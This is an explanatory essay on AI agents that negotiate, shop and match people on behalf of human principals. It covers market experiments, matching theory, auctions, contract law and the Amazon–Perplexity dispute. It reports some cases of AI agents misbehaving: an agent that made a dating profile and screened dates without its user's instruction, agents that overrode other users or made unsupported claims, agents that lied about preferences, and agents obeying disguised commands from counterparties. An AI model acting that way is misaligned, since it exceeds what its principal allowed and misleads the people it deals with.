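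The agents traded well with the knowledge they had. Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall mostly to what they didn't know about their principals. Unlike in a market where price is the main question, an agent here can negotiate perfectly and still buy the wrong book because it misjudged its principal's taste.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Project Deal, Anthropic's earlier office marketplace, found the same, but the reruns are better evidence because they repeated the same market many times. However, researchers wrote the instructions for the reruns, so the result doesn't show that what principals tell their agents hardly matters. The finding about missing information suggests that it matters a great deal.

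How much a longer conversation would help depends on why the agents were wrong. People can easily state some preferences when asked, such as a dislike of long novels. The workers on Prolific mostly had preferences of this kind, and their short descriptions were enough for a model to rank online tasks well. People discover other tastes only when they pick up the book. An agent could learn those from past choices, but few people have kept a record of the books they abandoned after 20 pages, and even fewer have a record of dates that a model could learn much from.

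Choosing a partner for someone is harder than choosing a book in other ways too. The partner has to like the person back, and a poor match can do more harm than a poor book, which wastes an evening or two. Two people with similar profiles may also be very different company, whereas ten books on a list can represent many others of the same genre.

### Matchmakers and agents that talk to each other

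In one design, an AI matchmaker interviews its users, compares their answers and suggests that two of them meet. The two people do all their own talking. In the other design, each user has a separate agent, and the agents talk to each other on their users' behalf before the users meet.

In 2024 Whitney Wolfe Herd, the founder of the large dating app Bumble, suggested that a user's AI "concierge" might one day go on dates with other people's concierges and then recommend a few people worth meeting. Bee, the assistant Bumble announced in March 2026, is closer to a matchmaker. It asks users in a private chat about their values and what they want from a relationship, and uses the answers to suggest a match.

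Liang argues that conversations between agents have an advantage over ordinary dating profiles because they can cover many subjects instead of a few fixed ones. But the agents can't reveal more about their users than the information the models already have. If one agent asks how the other's user handles an argument, and that user never discussed this, the answer is a guess. The conversation may be charming and still contain no information about the two people. A matchmaker with both users' answers could compare them directly and identify the questions nobody had answered.

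Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence for the matchmaker in *Worse Together*. They gave agents everyday tasks for simulated users who shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. The study didn't cover dating, and a couple deciding whether to meet have less to coordinate than a team. Still, an agent that makes unsupported claims about other people would be a serious problem in a dating service.

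One advantage of a separate agent is that it can be loyal to its user. A matchmaker serves both people and the company that runs it, and a company funded by subscriptions loses two customers when a match lasts. But a loyal agent that tries to get its user as many dates as possible has a reason to make the user's profile too flattering. If every agent does this, people go on more dates with partners who don't match their descriptions.

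### The student who hadn't asked for a date

MoltMatch is a dating site where AI agents create profiles and look for matches for the people they represent. In February 2026 the news agency AFP reported on a computer science student who had set up an agent with the software OpenClaw to see what it could do. The agent made a MoltMatch profile for him and began screening possible dates, although he hadn't told it to. He said the profile didn't show who he really was.

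The first failure was one of control rather than taste. The student had given the agent broad permission to explore, and it treated dating as part of that. Filtering made the mistake harder to undo, because he could find and delete the profile but would have had trouble finding out whom the agent had turned down. Other people's agents were also spending time on someone who had never said he was looking for a partner, and those people might have taken his profile as a sign of interest.

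A rule that an agent must ask before it creates a profile or contacts anyone would prevent this failure, but it would not stop an authorised agent from misrepresenting its user. To prevent that, users would have to see and correct what the agent says about them, which takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

### A trial with real dates

No dating service appears to have published a controlled comparison between agents and ordinary ways of meeting people. A service's own figures on how many introductions lead to dates wouldn't show whether agents work better, because people who sit through a long interview with an AI are probably more serious about dating in the first place. The number of dates is also a poor measure because an agent that flattered its users would raise it.

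A service could settle much of this by randomly assigning willing users to one of four sources of introductions: clones that talk to each other, an AI matchmaker, the service's existing method, or random pairing of people who meet each other's basic requirements. Neither person should know which method produced the introduction. After each date, both would say privately whether they wanted to meet again, and researchers would ask six months and a year later whether they were still together.

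The trial would have to be fairly large. If 20% of ordinary first dates ended with both people wanting another, and clones raised this to 25%, each group would need about 1,100 dates for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial should also count the users who dropped out and the hours everyone spent, since an agent that finds equally good partners in half the time would still be worth having.

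The service could test Liang's central claim by offering some users one date with their clone's best match and others two dates with random eligible people. The second group would then choose which of the two to see again. Varying the length of the interview would show whether clones keep improving as they learn more.

The service could also hide part of what it knows about randomly chosen users from the matching system. If those users then got fewer introductions, the service would be rewarding people for sharing data. If they got as many introductions but those went worse, the model would be guessing at the missing information.

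## Can market rules protect the principals?

An employer can change how it screens applicants, for instance with a dual-track rule, but it can't stop other people's agents from flooding the market or settling too early. Rules for the whole market might prevent this. Some of the best understood come from matching theory, including *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. The simulated marriage market used it for comparison.

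### How deferred acceptance works

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal want jobs, and firms X, Y and Z have one job each. The table shows everyone's preferences.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y | X | Z |
| Ben | X | Y | Z |
| Cal | X | Y | Z |
| Firm X | Ana | Cal | Ben |
| Firm Y | Ben | Ana | Cal |
| Firm Z | Ana | Ben | Cal |

Applicants apply to their first choice. Each firm provisionally keeps the best applicant it has seen and rejects the others, who then apply to the next firm on their lists.

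1. Ana applies to Y, while Ben and Cal apply to X. X keeps Cal and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Y, which prefers him to Ana and rejects her.
3. Ana applies to X, which prefers her to Cal and rejects him.
4. Cal applies to Y, which keeps Ben.
5. Cal applies to Z. Everyone now has a job, so the matches become final.

Ana gets X, Ben gets Y and Cal gets Z. This matching is stable. Cal would prefer either of the other jobs, but both firms prefer the person they have. In general, a matching μ gives applicant a the job μ(a) and firm f the hire μ(f). It is stable if everyone prefers their match to having none, and there is no pair in which a prefers f to μ(a) and f prefers a to μ(f).

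A matching is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. This one is efficient if we count the firms' preferences, but not if we count only the applicants'. Ana and Ben could swap jobs, which would give both their first choice and leave Cal where he is. But Cal and firm X would then prefer each other to their matches, so the swap would make the matching unstable. The conflict also arises in practice. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* notes that when New York used deferred acceptance to assign students to high schools, about 5% of students could have got a school they preferred.

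A procedure is *strategy-proof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Deferred acceptance has this property for applicants, because trying for a favourite job first never hurts their chances of getting a later one. Boston's schools once used a procedure that lacked this property, in which every acceptance was final. Under that procedure, Ben would apply to X, lose to Cal, find that Y had already taken Ana, and end up at Z. He could get Y by pretending it was his first choice.

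Firms can still gain by lying. Suppose a market has only two applicants, Ana and Ben, and two firms, X and Y. Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y, but X prefers Ben and Y prefers Ana. If the applicants propose, both get their first choice. But if X pretends Ana is unacceptable and rejects her, she applies to Y and displaces Ben, who then applies to X, so X gets its first choice. If the firms propose, both get their first choice without lying. A platform therefore favours one side when it decides who proposes. No procedure that always produces stable matchings can make honesty the best strategy for every participant.

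### Agents that negotiate and agents that submit rankings

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tests whether language models do better under these mechanisms than when they negotiate freely. Each market had five agents on each side, all built on either GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers used five sets of preferences, described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nursery places, and ran each combination 100 times. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible for them to lie profitably.

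In free negotiation, agents exchanged messages and could agree on a match in any of 30 rounds. In one version the researchers paired the agents at random each round, and in the other the applicants' agents chose whom to contact.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching at least 86% of the time in every combination. Negotiation between random pairs did so at most 60% of the time. When applicants' agents chose their contacts, the rate was mostly below 70%, but it reached 99% or 100% in three combinations. So agents can sometimes find a stable matching by themselves, but their success depends heavily on the participants' preferences.

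The simplest procedure, *random serial dictatorship*, did best on efficiency among applicants. Applicants take turns in a random order and pick their favourite of the remaining places, whatever the other side wants. The result was efficient at least 99% of the time, compared with at most 46% for negotiation between random pairs.

The table shows how often agents reported applicants' true rankings, next to results from earlier experiments with people. The efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance gives up some stability to allow swaps like Ana and Ben's.

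| Procedure | Strategy-proof for applicants | Honest agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The comparison between agents and people is fairest for the first two procedures, where both had the same preferences and instructions. Agents were more honest under the procedure that guarantees honesty is in a participant's interest, while people were more honest under the other. Some agents mentioned the relevant theory in their reasoning without being asked to. The researchers suggest that market designers publish clear explanations of their rules so that future models learn them.

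Agents did not always tell the truth when honesty was the best strategy. In *top trading cycles*, each applicant points to their favourite firm and each firm to its favourite applicant, and every applicant in a closed loop gets the firm they pointed to. In the example, Ana points to Y, Y to Ben, Ben to X and X to Ana, so Ana and Ben get their first choices. Honesty is always best for applicants here too, but Gemini's agents told the truth at rates mostly between 70% and 90%. GPT-5.2's agents lied more when the researchers called the market a job market, although the preferences and rules were the same.

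Under the old Boston procedure, agents lied often and usually gained from it, so a principal with an honest agent would have lost out. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, lies often backfired. A market for agents therefore needs rules that leave little to gain from lying and are simple enough for the agents to understand.

The study left out two problems that real markets would have. Only the applicants' agents submitted rankings, so the study didn't test whether employers' agents would lie, as firm X could. It also gave every agent its principal's exact preferences, which real agents may misjudge. If Ana's agent wrongly believes that Z, her last choice, is her favourite, deferred acceptance gives her Z. Mistakes about preferences, like those in the book swap, may therefore do more harm than strategic lies.

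### Auctions for the right to answer

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The bidders are all potential suppliers, so no buyer's agent bargains with a seller's agent. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality. A bidder's value for the prompt is its expected reward minus its running costs.

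Bidders have a reason to bid less than their value, and this can send a prompt to an agent with a lower value. If an agent with a value of 10 bids 5, one with a value of 8 can win by bidding 6, and the market loses 2. In theory, such bidding can waste up to 37% of the best possible total value. In a simulation with 110 models and more than 30,000 prompts, the auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible total, partly because most strong models had close rivals.

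That result is encouraging about efficiency, but it doesn't show that users benefit. Trivedi and colleagues assume that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so users gain nothing however well the auction works. The researchers also computed the bidding strategies instead of letting language models choose them.

A platform can increase competition by entering its own model. If that model is worth half as much as the best one on average, the guaranteed share of the best total rises from 63% to 82%. But the platform has to state its model's value honestly. If it claimed a value of 9 for a model worth 5, that model would beat a rival worth 8, and the user would get a worse answer.

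### When a new model changes the rules

Rules that work well with one set of models may work badly when new models are released. Shapira and colleagues added a regulator to their game in which two parties choose delegates. The regulator works out which of the available models the parties would choose under each set of rules, then picks the rules with the best result.

In one of their cases, Alice and Bob bargain over a sum of money that shrinks with delay. The regulator wants an even split and scores each deal as 1 − 4(p − 0.5)², where p is Alice's share. An even split scores 1, and a 55–45 split scores 0.99.

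| | Alice's agent | Bob's agent | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| New model, old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| New model, new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

At first, four models are available, and the rules keep each side's patience private. Then Alice releases a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro. If patience stayed private, she would use it, and Bob's payoff would fall to 0.40. To prevent this, the regulator lets each side know how patient the other is. Nobody uses Gemini 1.5 Pro under the new rules, but Alice's payoff is still 0.03 higher than before its release, and Bob's is 0.04 lower.

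Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. The regulator hasn't made a mistake, because once the new model exists, Bob gets 0.46 under the new rules and only 0.40 under the old ones. He still loses because Alice could use the model, even though she doesn't.

Banning Gemini 1.5 Pro would restore the original result in this case. But the effect became more common when Shapira and colleagues let the regulator ban any one model. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, it occurred in 40.6% of the releases that helped one party and hurt the other, up from 25.0% without the ban option. A regulator with this option chooses the rules and the ban together, so a release can lead it to change both, and the best ban may be on an older model.

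For any given set of models, the power to ban models can't lower the fairness a regulator achieves, because the regulator can always choose not to ban any. But that power can make it harder for Alice and Bob to predict who will gain from the next release.

The finding is a good reason to retest market rules after major releases, because the old rules were no longer the best after 43–53% of the releases in the study. The finding is weaker evidence that a company could manipulate a regulator on purpose, since the company would have to predict both the new rules and everyone's choice of agent. The models date from early 2025 or before. Each pair of models averaged only about 17 games under each set of rules, so chance may explain some of the small differences that made the regulator switch rules.

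### Whether an agent's deal binds its principal

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets two parties' software form a contract even if no person reviewed it. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* quotes Anthropic as writing, after Project Deal, that legal frameworks for AI models that make deals for people "simply don't exist yet". That goes too far for the basic question of whether there is a contract.

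The law is less clear when an agent does something its principal didn't want. One agent in Project Deal bought its principal a duplicate of a snowboard they already owned. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the deal usually still binds the principal if the other side reasonably believed the agent had permission. Courts may treat software similarly, but an article in Legal IT Insider raises the question of who should pay when an agent invents a detail or obeys a disguised command from the other side. Firms can't simply blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund.

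Principals would be poorly served if their agents' deals were always binding or never binding. Suppose a buyer sets a limit of 68 and the agent agrees to pay 80. If the deal is binding, the buyer pays for a mistake they had no chance to catch. If it isn't, sellers can't rely on any agent's word and have to check with its principal, which brings back much of the work that agents were supposed to remove. A payment system that enforces the buyer's limit without showing it to the seller would avoid both problems, though it wouldn't prevent the purchase of a second snowboard.

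### Disclosure

California bans using bots to sell people things while misleading them about whether they are dealing with a machine. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. These rules protect people who talk to machines, but they don't clearly require a shopping agent to identify itself to a website.

Disclosure can also hurt the agent's principal. A shop that recognises an agent can refuse to serve it, charge it more or try the manipulative tactics that worked in the restaurant experiment. Revealing which model the agent uses could be worse, since a seller has little reason to make a good offer to a model that usually accepts the first offer it receives. A disclosure rule would protect principals better if it also limited what the other side could do with the information.

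### Whether a platform may shut out other agents

Amazon's case against Perplexity involves both disclosure and access. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from the store.

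On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the software works. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Because Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's directly, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

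On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026), but the court left the ruling in place on September 10. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and that it also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

The ruling removes one legal means of keeping agents out but doesn't give them a right to enter. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service and that the court left contract claims open. The court also said the result might differ for agents with more autonomy or a direct connection to a shop's servers. An agent that searches and haggles for months while its owner's computer is off would probably need such a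 connection, so the ruling may give the least protection to the agents that could save people the most time.

Platforms have some legitimate reasons to restrict agents, such as fraud and server load. But they also have a commercial reason, because if outside agents can't enter, customers who want help have to use the platform's own agent. Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

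### Can a platform's own agent be loyal?

A platform's agent can have useful data on what is in stock, which sellers deliver late and which reviews are fake. Sharing one agent can also help when people want the same thing, as in the group tasks where a single agent did better than separate ones. But the platform may earn more when its customer makes a worse choice.

Suppose a buyer would pay 100 for either of two coffee machines. The first costs 70 and earns the platform a commission of 7. The second costs 80 and earns the platform a commission of 8, plus 9 from the manufacturer for promoting the machine. The buyer is better off by 10 with the first, but the platform earns 10 more from the second. A commission also gives the platform less reason to have the agent bargain. If the platform takes 10% of the price, it loses 10 cents for every dollar the agent saves the buyer, unless lower prices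 bring in enough extra sales to make up the loss.

The platform might resist this temptation for fear of losing customers. If a customer is worth 200 in future profit and would leave after discovering that the agent had steered them to the more expensive machine, steering is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. The chance could easily be that low, because a slightly worse recommendation is probably even harder to spot than the worse prices in Project Deal.

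An outside agent won't necessarily act in the buyer's interest either, because its developer may also take commissions from shops. That depends on how the agent's supplier makes money. A fixed subscription, for example, removes the reason to recommend the more expensive coffee machine.

Lawmakers could require agent providers to act in their users' interests and disclose payments from sellers, much as lawyers have duties to their clients. To detect violations, a regulator or consumer group could give the same shopping requests to a platform's agent and several outside ones, then compare the total cost and quality of what they chose. Cooley reports that Amazon argued Perplexity's assistant might not pick the best price or product, and that the court found the evidence for this weak. The same test could provide better evidence about both companies' agents.

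This only works if outside agents can use the store, so open access also helps customers who never use an outside agent. If published comparisons raised the chance of discovery in the example from 2% to 10%, the platform's expected loss from steering a customer would rise from 4 to 20, and it would earn more by recommending the cheaper machine.
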